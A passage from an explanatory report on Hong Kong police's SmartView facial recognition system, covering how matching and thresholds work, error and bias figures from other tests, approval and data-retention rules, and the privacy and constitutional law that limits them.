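Next, the software turns the picture into a facial template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train it on millions of photographs, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. No single number has a simple meaning, such as the width of a nose or the distance between the eyes.

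A common way to score how alike two templates are is cosine similarity. If the templates are a and b, each with n numbers, then:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The "length" of a template is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the two lists are proportional and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. If the score passes the threshold, the system reports a possible match. The chance that the two faces belong to the same person also depends on how many other faces the software has compared and on whether the person sought was there, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance.

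### Why not set a very high threshold?

Two pictures of one person never give identical templates, since the light, the expression and the angle of the head change. Some strangers also look very alike. Some pairs of pictures of the same person therefore score lower than some pairs of different people, and no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the system misses more of the people it should find.

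British police faced this problem with the software they use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. They raised the match threshold after tests showed that false matches were more common for some groups than others. The share of searches that produced a possible match then dropped from 56 to 14 per cent, according to police documents reported by The Guardian in December 2025. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and police chiefs restored the lower threshold.

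The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. In a search for a missing elderly man with dementia, a low threshold makes sense because a missed sighting could lead to his death, while a false alert may only take ten minutes of an officer's time and lead to a passer-by being politely questioned. In a search for an armed robber, a false match could lead officers to stop or arrest an innocent person, which is a reason to set the threshold higher. The Hong Kong police have not said whether they use different thresholds for different searches.

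### How do the two kinds of search work?

In a retrospective search, the officers' choice of cameras and hours affects accuracy as well as speed. If a shop was robbed at 3 p.m. and officers search the next hour of footage from the nearest 20 cameras, the suspect very probably appears somewhere in it, and the software has relatively few strangers to confuse with the suspect. Searching a week of footage from the whole city would produce far more false matches.

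For a real-time alert, the software has to process video as it arrives, and nobody knows in advance whether the person will pass a camera. In November 2026, the police gave missing elderly people as an example of this use, but Senior Superintendent Leung's description in July 2025, reported by RTHK, also covered suspects. The February 2026 paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council mentions "early identification" of wanted persons, which would be hard to achieve with recordings alone.

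Besides the missing person with dementia found in October, the police described a robbery case from their tests. 森焱 reported that the computer used the suspect's face to detect where the suspect reappeared after the crime, and that officers made an arrest. It is unclear from this report whether the computer found the suspect in live video or in a recording.

It is also unclear when the system makes templates of passers-by. It could process recordings only when officers ask for a search, or it could make templates of everyone as the video comes in and store them. The computing limit and the choice of specific clips suggest the first design. But according to Sing Tao's account in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*, the police defended keeping facial data for longer than footage partly on the grounds that it takes up little storage and some crimes come to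 light months later. That argument makes most sense if the stored data covers people nobody was looking for at the time. With the second design, a person could be in the searchable records without ever having been searched for.

### Does the system run around the clock?

It is plausible that the police lack the computing power to run facial recognition on every camera at once, because the network is so large. At 25 frames a second, 60,000 cameras would produce about 130 billion frames a day. Even if the software examined only two frames a second from each camera, it would have to search 120,000 frames for faces every second.

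Finding the faces and making the templates takes most of the computing. Comparing two templates takes only a few hundred multiplications, which a modern computer does in a tiny fraction of a second. Once the system has made a template of a passer-by, it can compare it with 1,000 wanted faces almost as easily as with one. Limited computing power therefore restricts how many cameras the police can analyse at a time, but hardly restricts how many people they can look for.

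The conflicting reports about the system's hours come from the same officer, Leung, who also compared the technology to "thousands of eyes" working day and night, according to The Standard. He may have been describing what the software can do in one case and how the police plan to use it in the other. A report in ID Tech, a trade news site, supports this reading. It quoted a superintendent who said the police would activate the function only to investigate crimes or search for high-risk missing people.

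Even if facial recognition stays off until an officer approves a search, the police could still scan a lot of faces. In a city of 7.5 million people, some serious case is always open, so a camera at a busy interchange could be running searches most of the time. The police have not said how many cameras the system can analyse at once.

### How many false alerts could one search produce?

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the cameras running facial recognition capture 2 million faces in a day, and the police are looking for one person, who passes a camera once. Suppose also that the software makes one false match in every 100,000 comparisons and never misses the right person.

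The software makes 2 million comparisons and wrongly reports a match in about 1 of every 100,000, so it produces about 20 false alerts and one correct one. Each alert therefore has about a 1 in 21 chance of showing the right person, even though the software was right in 99.999 per cent of its comparisons. If the person sought doesn't pass a camera that day, all the alerts are false.

The next table adds a higher threshold and a watch list of 100 people, 10 of whom pass a camera once that day. The higher threshold cuts false matches to one in a million comparisons, but the software recognises only 70 per cent of the people it should.

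| Invented case | Comparisons | False alerts | Genuine alerts (average) | False alerts per genuine one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, lower threshold | 2 million | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| One person, higher threshold | 2 million | 2 | 0.7 | about 3 |
| 100 people, lower threshold | 200 million | 2,000 | 10 | 200 |
| 100 people, higher threshold | 200 million | 200 | 7 | about 29 |

False alerts increase in proportion to the length of the watch list, because the software compares every passer-by with everyone on it. Genuine alerts increase only if the people added to the list pass a camera, so adding people who have left the city produces only false alerts.

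A narrow retrospective search should be much more reliable on the same assumptions. If the chosen recordings contain 10,000 faces, the lower threshold gives an average of 0.1 false matches per search, or about one in every ten searches. The suspect is also much more likely to be in the footage, so a match is more likely to be correct than one with the same score from a citywide search.

Real errors are spread less evenly than in the example. Someone who closely resembles the wanted person may set off an alert at every camera on the way to work, and again the next morning, while most people never set one off.

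### How accurate are systems that others have tested?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of facial recognition. In its recent rounds, the leading algorithms searched a gallery of 12 million people and failed to find the right one well under 1 per cent of the time. These tests used still pictures, most of them taken for official purposes with the person facing the camera. In a 2017 NIST study that used video of people who were not cooperating, error rates were much higher and depended heavily on where the cameras stood. Software has improved a great deal since, but the police still can't judge from a good score on portraits how a camera on a lamppost will perform.

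Tests on British streets come closer to what Hong Kong is doing. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police tested their system with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In the live test, which the laboratory reported in 2023, volunteers walked past police cameras among members of the public, so the testers knew how often the system should have reacted. At a threshold of 0.6, it recognised the volunteers 89 per cent of the time. It gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watch list held 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000.

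Both results equal about one false match in 60 million comparisons, a rate 600 times lower than at the lower threshold in the invented example. At that rate, searching for one person among 2 million face captures a day would cause about one false alert a month. A watch list of 1,000 people would cause about 33 a day, and one of 10,000 would cause more than 300. With software this accurate, false alerts are a minor problem in a search for one missing person, but a serious one if the police look for thousands of people across a large network.

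London has also published results from ordinary police work. The Metropolitan Police mount cameras on or near a van in a busy place, put up signs and station officers nearby, and the software compares passers-by with a watch list. In October 2025 the force reported that it had counted more than 3 million faces in the year to September, with a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, or about ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. None of those alerts led to an arrest. The operations led to 962 arrests in the same period, almost a hundred for every false alert, according to figures in the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

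A later statement, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reported 12 false alerts "last year", again from more than 3 million faces. The two counts probably cover different twelve-month periods, and their false alert rates are nearly the same.

These strong results suggest that live facial recognition need not flood officers with false alerts. But nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the vans without setting off an alert, because only a test with volunteers can measure that. The force also chooses where and when to send the vans, and it uses a stricter threshold, 0.64, than the laboratory used when it measured the 89 per cent. At London's rate, scanning 2 million faces daily would produce six or seven false alerts a day, or more than 2,000 a year. Hong Kong's figure could be lower with a shorter watch list, or higher with worse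 camera positions.

In a trial by the British Transport Police, cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces at busy London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The group, which campaigns against the technology, called the figures "laughable". The false alert rate was almost the same as the one the Metropolitan Police reported, but at that force's rate of arrests per face, the trial would also have led to about 100 arrests. Perhaps the watch list was short, few people on it used those stations at those hours, or the software missed them.

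### Do the errors fall evenly on everyone?

Eight of the ten or so false alerts in London's 2025 report involved black people. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Its significance depends on what share of the people scanned were black, and they were not a cross-section of London because police send the vans to selected places. If half were black, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of eight or more of ten false alerts involving black people, which is just short of the usual standard for significance. If the share was the same as in London's population, about one in seven, the chance would be about four in a million. The make-up of the watch list matters too, since people tend to be mistaken for others of the same ethnicity. Ten cases are too few to prove that the software is biased or to give much reassurance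 that it isn't.

The National Physical Laboratory's live test found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6. At lower thresholds, black people were more likely to trigger a false alert. A high threshold can therefore reduce both unfairness and the total number of errors.

In results published in December 2025, the laboratory found much larger differences in the older software that British police used on the Police National Database. It measured how often a search for somebody who was not in the test database still returned a match. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people. Among black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women. The British government said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in testing.

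A 2019 NIST study is more relevant to Hong Kong, where about 92 per cent of residents are ethnic Chinese. NIST tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs and found that many of them made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. However, some algorithms developed in China made few false matches on East Asian faces. Algorithms tend to be most accurate on the kinds of faces that are most common in their training data, so it is important to know who SmartView's supplier is when judging its accuracy. Software that works well on most Hong Kong residents could still do worse on the city's South Asian residents or its many Filipino and Indonesian domestic workers, and only a test on those groups would show whether it does.

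The same study found more false matches for women than for men, and more for children and old people than for people of other ages. The police's favourite example of a good use is finding missing elderly people, and in a statement reported by Zhao they added children lost in large crowds. These faces may be among the harder ones for the software to tell apart. A false alert does little harm in such a search, so the higher error rate is not a strong reason against using the software for it, but success in finding missing elderly people wouldn't show how the system performs with suspects.

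### What do light, angles, masks and ageing do?

Cameras above a street are badly placed for capturing faces. If a camera is five metres up a lamppost, it films a pedestrian four metres from the post at a downward angle of about 40 degrees, so the picture shows a lot of her forehead and hair. When she is 15 metres away, the angle is a much better 13 degrees, but her face is only a third as wide in the picture. If the picture is 3,840 pixels across and covers 20 metres of street, her face is about 30 pixels wide, which gives far less detail than a passport photograph.

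Zooming in can help, but the two cameras on each police patrol car cannot zoom, tilt or pan, according to The Standard. They are closer to head height than a lamppost camera, though, which improves the angle.

At night, a camera needs a longer exposure to collect enough light, so a moving face blurs. A bright shop window behind someone can leave the face in shadow. Such pictures mostly cause missed matches, because the template lacks the details that distinguish the person. They can also cause false matches if the software produces similar templates from poor pictures of different people.

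Masks hide the nose and mouth, so the software has only the eyes, eyebrows and forehead to compare. In July 2020 NIST drew digital masks on photographs and tested 89 algorithms built before the pandemic. The best algorithms failed to match a person with their own earlier photograph about 0.3 per cent of the time without a mask and about 5 per cent with one. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20 to 50 per cent of masked faces. Developers have since trained their software on masked faces, and later versions did better. All those photographs were of good quality, so a masked face seen at a steep angle in poor light would be harder to match.

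Many people in Hong Kong wear masks when they have a cold, so this affects more than criminals. Commissioner Chow's assurance about disguises, reported by Sing Tao, was about catching people and doesn't necessarily mean the software can recognise a masked face. Officers can also follow someone's clothes from camera to camera, trace a car by its number plate or look for footage from before the person put the mask on.

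Faces change with age, so the longer the gap between two pictures, the more likely the software is to miss a match. The police plan to ask families for a recent photograph of a missing relative, which largely avoids the problem, but for a fugitive they may have only a picture from an arrest many years ago. Children's faces change fastest, so even a photograph from last year may work poorly.

### Have the Hong Kong police published any accuracy figures?

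The police do not appear to have published a threshold or an error rate for SmartView, or the name of the company that supplies its facial recognition software. The funding paper for the security panel says an AI toolbox will help officers search for people in a "speedier and more precise manner", but not how precise the searches will be. The pre-launch version of the Hong Kong Police Force's page on SmartView mentions independent assessments of privacy and information security, but no test of how accurately the system recognises faces. The budget includes money for testing and commissioning the equipment, which may cover accuracy, although the paper doesn't mention it.

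The two cases from the trial show that the system can find a real person on real cameras, but they do not give an error rate. To work one out, the police would have to say how many searches they ran, how often the system missed someone who was there and how many wrong people it flagged. Officers review every match before acting on it, which should stop many errors from affecting the public, but the police have not said how many matches officers reject.

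Chow's worry that offenders could exploit technical details is a fair reason not to reveal which disguises defeat the software or which cameras are running it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of false alerts, because knowing how many innocent people the system flagged last month wouldn't help a robber escape. London's police publish their false alerts and their threshold, and they still make arrests.

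## Who may search for a face, and how long are the records kept?

An officer needs permission from a colleague of at least inspector rank to search for a face with SmartView. The police have described several other checks, some before the search and some after, and officers carry out nearly all of them. The rules do not appear to be public. The Hong Kong Police Force promises a "comprehensive and robust internal guideline" on its SmartView page but does not give its contents, so the details come from press reports of the November 2026 briefing and the force's statement to the Global Times two days after the launch.

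### What happens before a search?

In a hypothetical case, a man with a knife robs a watch shop in Kwun Tong, a busy district in eastern Kowloon, on the evening of 1 December 2026 and leaves on foot. The shop's own camera films his face, and a detective wants to know where he went.

Before she can open any SmartView footage, her request must pass an internal test of two questions, according to *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入*, which cites Sing Tao and The Standard. The first is whether the inquiry really needs SmartView, which is easy to answer here because nobody knows the man's name. The second is whether the cameras and hours she has chosen fit the purpose of the investigation. This should stop her from asking for a week of footage from all over Kowloon when an hour from the streets around the shop would do. It also fits PCPD's *Guidance on the Use of CCTV Surveillance* (2025), in which the Privacy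 Commissioner's office tells camera operators to "clearly determine the extent of monitoring required". The reports do not make clear whether the detective answers the questions herself or a superior does.

The two questions apply to viewing footage, with or without facial recognition. According to The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026), she also needs authorisation from an inspector or a more senior officer to search for the man's face. The force told the Global Times that officers need a supervisor's approval before each use.

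Inspectors rank just above sergeants and often lead teams of detectives. The published accounts include no requirement that the approving officer be independent of the case, so the detective's team leader could presumably give permission. The team leader would know enough about the robbery to judge whether a search is needed, but would also want the case solved.

The published rules don't set a minimum seriousness for offences either. SmartView's stated purposes are broad enough for an inspector to approve a search for a shoplifter, and no report mentions a requirement for higher-ranking approval in sensitive cases, such as political offences. The question about necessity should filter out trivial requests, but how well it works depends on how strict the inspectors are.

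It is also unclear what counts as one "use". A search through an hour of recordings ends when the software finishes. If the detective also wants a real-time alert in case the robber comes back to Kwun Tong, it could run for weeks. The police do not seem to have said when an approval expires or whether the inspector has to renew it.

Once the inspector agrees, one of a small number of trained officers runs the search. The force hasn't said how many there are or where they work. If they work separately from the detectives, they might question a badly justified request, but if they are detectives searching in their own cases, limiting searches to trained officers mainly ensures that they know how to use the software.

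So far, nobody outside the police has taken part in the decision to search for a face, except in missing-person cases, where the police ask relatives to authorise the search. The relatives can agree only on behalf of the missing person, not the passers-by. The owner of a connected camera may not know about the search.

### Who checks the match, and who checks the officers?

Suppose the software reports three possible matches for the robber. One is 200 metres from the shop, a few minutes after the robbery. The other two are an hour later, at the same moment but several kilometres apart. At least one of those two must be wrong, and an officer has to look at the pictures and decide which matches are correct.

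People are worse at matching faces to photographs than they tend to think. In a 2014 experiment led by the psychologist David White, Australian passport officers wrongly accepted about 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. The police officer's task may be harder, because the software picks out the passers-by who look most like the suspect. Human review will catch obvious mistakes, such as a match with someone of the wrong age, but it gives less protection to a person who closely resembles the suspect.

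The force therefore promises that officers will use other investigative methods before they decide on further action, Zhao reported. In the robbery case, they could compare the man's clothes in the different pictures, show the shop assistant a photograph or find out whether he used a travel card at a station. Outsiders may become involved at this point, such as witnesses or companies that hold records. Officers normally need a magistrate's warrant to search a suspect's home, but that step comes after the face search.

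This safeguard depends on what the police mean by "action". An arrest surely counts, but stopping someone to check an identity card may not. After a real-time alert, officers may have only a few minutes before they lose the person flagged in a train station. Their other inquiries might then consist of looking at the picture again and questioning that person.

The force says it logs every operation and, as a final check, reviews the logs for compliance. This could deter an officer from using the system to follow a former girlfriend, for example, if the reviewer compares each search with a real case and asks why the officer needed it. A reviewer who only confirms that an inspector approved the search will not detect an approval that the inspector should have refused. The force does not say in its statement who the reviewers are or how many searches they examine.

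The police hire outside consultants to assess privacy and information security for the system as a whole, but nothing on the SmartView page suggests that the consultants examine whether a detective had a good reason to search for a particular face. Commissioner Chow said the system follows the principle of checks and balances, 星島日報 reported. In the published accounts, those checks consist of officers supervising other officers, which is why some critics want supervision from outside the force.

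### How long do the police keep the footage?

The police generally delete footage after about a month. The force's own statement of 18 November gives the limit as 31 days, as do the news sites HK01 and ID Tech, while Hong Kong Free Press and Sing Tao give it as 30.

In July 2025, The Standard reported that the police would keep footage for 30 days unless they needed it for an investigation or as evidence in court. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* reports that in November 2026, The Standard and Sing Tao described the exception as covering cases where keeping the data is in the public interest. This may be shorthand for the same rule, but "public interest" could also cover footage that no investigator has asked for, such as recordings of a large demonstration, so the wording gives the police more discretion.

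In the robbery case, either version would let the detective keep the clips that show the suspect, so the passers-by in those clips would also stay on file. The rest of that evening's footage should be deleted by about 1 January 2027.

The force also told the Global Times that it would keep personal data from SmartView for no more than six months. That is very unlikely to be the whole rule, because a robbery trial may begin a year after the crime and prosecutors will still need the pictures. Presumably the police copy evidence into a case file, which they keep under different rules.

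### What is the longer record for?

The police may keep facial recognition data for up to 180 days. The force confirmed this figure in the statement of 18 November, though before the launch some news outlets had attributed it only to unnamed sources. If the period starts when a camera films the face, the police could keep data from the evening of the robbery until 30 May 2027, five months longer than the footage. They could keep it longer if the period starts when officers run a search.

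Reports differ on what the record contains. Hong Kong Free Press and The Collective HK said it includes information such as times and locations. ID Tech also listed photographs of faces. Sing Tao mentioned feature data, which suggests that the police keep facial templates too.

HK01's sources said the police can use the record to find out when, where and on which camera a person they searched for appeared, even after deleting the footage. Suppose detectives arrest a man for the Kwun Tong robbery in March 2027 and he insists he was at home that evening. The video is gone, apart from any clips the detective saved, but the record may still show that the software matched his face at a station in Kwun Tong ten minutes after the robbery.

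If the record holds only times and places, however, neither an officer nor the man's lawyer can check that match by looking at the picture again. A false match that officers missed in December would look the same in March as a correct one. Keeping a photograph of the face would solve this, but the police would then have a picture of the person for months after they were supposed to have deleted the video.

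The police justified the longer period by citing the small amount of storage involved, crimes that happened six months or a year before, and better value for money, according to Sing Tao.

Half a year of face templates from a large camera network could take up less space than a month of video from one camera. If a template consists of 512 four-byte numbers, it takes up about two kilobytes, so a system that saved 2 million templates a day would fill about 740 gigabytes in 180 days. A single camera recording at four megabits a second fills about 1,300 gigabytes in a month.

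But low cost doesn't show that the police need the data, and it would apply just as well to keeping faces for ten years. The argument about old crimes doesn't fit the 180-day limit well either. The police will already have deleted data from a crime committed a year ago, and they will have deleted data from one committed six months ago or be about to. These examples would justify a longer period than the police chose, so they don't explain the choice of 180 days, and they could be used to argue for extending it.

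### Whose faces are in the record?

How much the 180-day limit matters depends mostly on whether the data covers only people the police have searched for or everyone who passed a camera. The anoni.net community found no answer in the news coverage up to 8 November. The police statement of 18 November used the term "facial recognition data" without defining it, and the pre-launch version of the SmartView page gives no retention period.

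The press reports contain conflicting clues. HK01 referred to people the police had searched for, and the times and locations in Hong Kong Free Press's account could be a list of search results. Both suggest a record limited to searches. Limited computing power also makes a complete record of the city unlikely for now. But the police's argument about old crimes suggests a broader record, since a list of earlier searches will rarely help if a victim reports a crime five months late.

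HK01's wording doesn't make clear whether the system stores faces before the police search for them. If the police first search for a man in March and find out where he was in December, he counts as a person they searched for. But they could find this out only if the system had already stored his face in December, along with the faces of other people nobody was looking for.

A narrow record would contain only sightings of the robber and perhaps a few passers-by whom the software had mistaken for him, so most residents would never be in it. It would still be a problem for those passers-by, particularly if it led detectives to believe the robber had been in their street. But the police could not use it to reconstruct the movements of someone they had never looked for.

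If the record includes everyone, it would be far more revealing. A woman who passes five working cameras on her way to the office and the same five on her way home would appear in it about 1,300 times in 180 days, counting only her working days. Officers could use the times and places to work out roughly where she lives and works, even if she had first come to their attention that morning. With cameras in the right places, they could also learn which clinic or church she visits and who usually walks beside her. An inspector's approval would control who may search the record, but the system would already have collected the data without that approval. Deleting the video after a month would also do much less to protect her privacy, since the police would still know where she had been.

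A third possibility, between these two, is that the system may store the faces of everyone who appears in the footage it searches. In that case, the detective's search of an hour of video from around the watch shop could put several thousand shoppers into the record until the end of May. This would be compatible with the limit on computing power and would give the police some of the benefit they claim for old crimes. The record would grow with every search that an inspector approved, and would be detailed around busy stations and places with a lot of crime but almost empty for quiet streets.

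Residents who request their own data may not learn which kind of record the police keep. The SmartView page links to a form for data access requests, but as of 8 November the reports did not make clear whether such a request would cover facial recognition data. If the system stores the faces of unnamed passers-by, the police would probably have to search it for the applicant's face to answer a request.

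## Which laws limit the police use of facial recognition?

Hong Kong has no law specifically on facial recognition. The main limits on the police come from the Privacy Ordinance, a general data protection law from the 1990s, and from the right to privacy in the city's Bill of Rights. A law on covert surveillance sometimes requires officers to get a judge's permission, but it almost certainly doesn't cover cameras in plain view.

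### What does the Privacy Ordinance require of the police?

Hong Kong's *Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* binds the government as well as private companies, so the police have to follow it. The official text as of October 2022 contains six data protection principles. The table shows how the exemptions for crime and for security affect each of them.

| Principle | Main requirement | Can the crime or security exemption lift it? |
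|---|---|---|
| 1. Collection | A lawful purpose, fair means, no excessive data, and notice to the person | No, but a separate exception can lift the duty to give notice |
| 2. Accuracy and retention | Practicable steps to keep data accurate, and to keep it no longer than necessary | No |
| 3. Use | No new purpose without the person's consent | Yes |
| 4. Security | Protection against unauthorised access, loss or use | No |
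| 5. Openness | Practicable steps to let people find out about policies and the kinds of data held | No |
| 6. Access | A right to see one's own data and ask for corrections | Yes |

The first principle requires that collection be "necessary for or directly related to" a lawful purpose, so the police need not prove that they could not have caught a robber without the cameras. But the data must also not be excessive. Searching an hour of footage near a robbed shop should easily meet that condition, but storing a face template for everyone who passed a camera in six months would be much harder to defend.

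The ordinance does not set a fixed number of days for keeping data. The police told Zhao that their limits of 31 days for footage and 180 days for facial recognition data comply with privacy law, but the force chose those limits itself and must be able to show that it needs the data for that long. An organisation may keep data it no longer needs if doing so is in the public interest, which may be the source of the "public interest" exception mentioned in some newspaper reports.

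Neither exemption applies to the fifth principle, which requires the police to take practicable steps to let people find out what kind of data they hold. But the police have still not made clear whose faces are in the 180-day record.

A court ruling from 2000 leaves some doubt about whether the principles protect passers-by. The magazine Eastweek had photographed a woman in the street without her knowledge and published the picture with mocking remarks about her clothes. The Court of Appeal ruled by a majority that the magazine had not collected her personal data, because it neither knew nor cared who she was. The majority held that collecting personal data means compiling information about someone the collector has identified or wants to identify.

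On that reasoning, the police collect the personal data of a robber they are looking for, but perhaps not of a shopper whose facial measurements the software immediately discards. The argument is much weaker if they store the shopper's template, because they would be keeping it to find her later. The Privacy Commissioner's office (PCPD) considers that recording people "for identification purposes" may amount to collecting personal data. The police have not publicly relied on the Eastweek ruling, and they describe what SmartView gathers as personal data.

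### When can the police set the principles aside?

The crime exemption, section 58 of the ordinance, lets an organisation use data for a new purpose without consent, or refuse a person access to their data, if following the normal rule would be likely to hamper the prevention or detection of crime or the arrest of offenders. Section 57 does the same for security, defence and international relations. PCPD's summary of the exemptions, *Table 1*, confirms that both sections affect only principles 3 and 6. An official who invokes "crime" or "national security" is therefore still bound by the rules on excessive collection, accuracy, retention and data security.

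The duty to give notice has its own exception, which applies if a notice would be likely to defeat a purpose such as detecting crime. The police could rely on this exception for a hidden camera in a drug investigation. It is less useful for SmartView, because the police put up notices near their own cameras and want the public to know about the cameras as a deterrent.

Both exemptions depend on the circumstances of the case. PCPD's guidance gives the example of a building manager whom the police ask for recordings during a criminal investigation. The manager may consider relying on section 58, because there is a crime and a reason to think that withholding the recordings would hamper the investigation. But a camera with a standing connection sends pictures to the police system before anyone has committed a crime. The owner could argue instead that the camera was always meant to prevent crime,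 so no exemption is needed. That is plausible for a security camera at a mall entrance, but less so for one installed to count customers.

The ordinance also makes it easy to justify a search for a missing person. If someone is in a life-threatening situation, an organisation does not have to give notice or follow the limit on using data for new purposes where doing so would hamper efforts to identify or rescue them. This could well cover an elderly person with dementia who has wandered away from a care home.

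Section 57 allows the Chief Executive, who heads the Hong Kong government, or the Chief Secretary, the next most senior official, to certify that the security exemption applies to certain data. In the certificate, they can order the Privacy Commissioner not to inspect or investigate, and the Commissioner must obey. The Chief Secretary also chairs the committee that gave SmartView its guiding principles, according to the February 2026 paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council. There is no public sign that either official has issued such a certificate for SmartView. If one did and included the order, the police would still have to follow the remaining data protection principles, but the Commissioner could not check whether they were doing so for the data covered by the certificate.

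The ordinance does little to restrict the police from sharing data with authorities outside Hong Kong. In section 58, "crime" includes an offence under another place's laws when the data is used in law enforcement cooperation with that place. Section 33, which would restrict transfers of personal data out of Hong Kong, was still marked "not yet in operation" in the 2022 text, 26 years after the ordinance began to take effect.

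### Does the law give faces special protection?

The Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance has no special category for facial images, fingerprints or other biometric data, so a facial template has the same basic legal status as a delivery address. Sensitivity still matters under the fourth data protection principle, which requires an organisation to consider the kind of data and the harm a leak could do when it decides how to protect it. Sensitivity could also affect whether a court or the Privacy Commissioner regards a collection of data as excessive.

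Section 30, a little-noticed part of the ordinance, might restrict watch lists. Under it, an organisation may not run a "matching procedure" unless everyone concerned consents, the Commissioner approves it, or the law otherwise allows it. The term covers an automated comparison of data about ten or more people with data collected about them for a different purpose, if the result could be used against any of them. The exemptions for crime and security do not mention this rule.

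A search for one robber falls outside the definition because it concerns fewer than ten people. A watch list of 100 wanted people might fall within it, particularly if their photographs were collected for another purpose, such as issuing licences. The police could answer that the purposes are the same because they took both the photographs and the street footage to detect crime. No court or regulator seems to have applied section 30 to face searches, so its application to watch lists is only a possible argument. If it did apply, the Commissioner would have a say before a search, which nobody outside the force now has in a criminal case.

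### What has the Privacy Commissioner said about SmartView?

The Privacy Commissioner's office (PCPD) published its current guidance on surveillance cameras on 27 October 2025 (*Privacy Commissioner's Office Issues New Guidance and Leaflets*, 2025). The guidance applies to anyone who operates cameras, not specifically to the police. PCPD wrote that using facial recognition or tracking individuals "must be supported by strong justification", because people do not normally expect to be identified or followed.

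Operators should also look for less intrusive solutions, consult the people affected where practicable, and carry out a privacy impact assessment before they install or use a system. The assessment examines how many people the system affects, how it could harm them and how to reduce that harm. In a newspaper article the following month, PCPD (2025) wrote that cameras in crime "black spots", for example, may be justified. This supports the first phase of SmartView better than the later phases, which extend to major roads and transport interchanges.

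The guidance has limited legal force because PCPD offers it for general reference, not as a formal code of practice. The Commissioner can issue such codes, and a breach of one counts as evidence in proceedings under the ordinance. An operator that ignored the guidance would not automatically break the law, though the Commissioner would presumably apply the same reasoning when judging whether data collection was excessive.

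The Commissioner's view of SmartView is known only from what the police have said. According to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*, the officer who reported that the Commissioner saw "absolutely no problem" was talking about connecting mall cameras. His remark does not show whether the Commissioner has approved facial recognition, because a mall could lawfully share its pictures with the police even if a particular way of searching them for faces was excessive.

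The anoni.net community found no statement from the Commissioner, but it could not open the press release page on the office's website, so it may have missed one.

According to *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入*, the police said they based their operating procedures on an independent privacy impact assessment and on discussions with the Commissioner's office. The budget for the second and third phases also provides for an assessment, as part of a HK$90.9 million item that includes testing and security audits. The police do not appear to have published any of this work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assessors examined facial recognition or only the cameras, whether they knew about the 180-day record, or what they advised. The ordinance does not require organisations to carry out or publish such assessments.

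### Why did the Commissioner check a housing estate?

On 13 November 2026, three days before the police switched on facial recognition, the Commissioner's office announced a compliance check on Laguna City, a private housing estate in eastern Kowloon where the management company was installing gates that would recognise residents' faces. According to *Facial recognition gates at Hong Kong's Laguna City* (2026), another digest by the anoni.net community, the office acted on its own initiative, said more than 8,000 households might be involved and asked the company for more information. The gates were not yet in use, and a district councillor said they were due to start in January.

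The office said it was concerned because "facial images constitute sensitive personal data". It said it wanted to make sure the company followed the ordinance, particularly the rules on data security. A compliance check is only a request for information and does not mean the company has done anything wrong.

The same reasoning would apply to SmartView, which involves far more people. The Commissioner has an express power to inspect government departments' data systems and does not need a complaint to do so. Yet the office does not seem to have announced a similar check on the police.

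There are some innocent explanations. The police say they consulted the Commissioner beforehand, while the estate's management company may not have. The police also have a stronger reason to search for faces than a company that wants to let residents through a gate more easily. But in its earlier guidance on biometric data, the office recommends offering an alternative where practicable, such as a smartcard instead of a fingerprint scan at work. Laguna City could let residents keep their door cards, whereas a pedestrian who doesn't want SmartView to measure her face can only avoid the cameras or cover up.

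The office may have examined SmartView just as closely in private. If so, it could publish its advice, or at least a summary.

### Would facial recognition pass the constitutional test?

Article 14 of the Hong Kong Bill of Rights protects people against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy. The Basic Law gives this right constitutional force, so a court can strike down a government measure that violates it.

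The government could first argue that a street camera does not interfere with privacy, because anyone there can see who walks past. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary camera. It is less convincing for a system that can pick one person out of thousands of recordings, because a passer-by who notices a stranger will not normally remember her face for six months or know where else she went.

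If facial recognition interferes with privacy, it needs a basis in law that is clear enough for people to know roughly what the authorities may do. The police have a general statutory duty to prevent and detect crime, but the detailed rules for face searches are in an unpublished internal guideline. This may be the system's weakest point in court, because a judge could find a general duty sufficient for brief, targeted searches but not for a large store of biometric data.

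In 2006 a Hong Kong judge ruled that an executive order by the Chief Executive was not enough to authorise covert surveillance of private communications, for which the Basic Law requires "legal procedures". The government had six months to fix the problem, and the legislature passed a new law that August. The ruling is an imperfect precedent for facial recognition because the Basic Law protects communications more explicitly than a person's movements in the street.

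The measure must also be proportionate. The Court of Final Appeal set out a four-step test for this in a 2016 case brought by Hysan, a property company that objected to planning restrictions on its land. The measure must have a legitimate aim, be rationally connected to that aim, go no further than necessary, and strike a fair balance between the benefit to society and the burden on the individuals affected.

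A search for the hypothetical watch-shop robber in Kwun Tong would probably pass. Catching an armed robber is a legitimate aim, and looking for his face near the shop is a sensible way to do it. If officers search only nearby cameras and the hour after the robbery, they do little more than necessary. The software measures several thousand shoppers' faces, but if it then discards their templates, the burden on each shopper is small compared with the benefit of an arrest.

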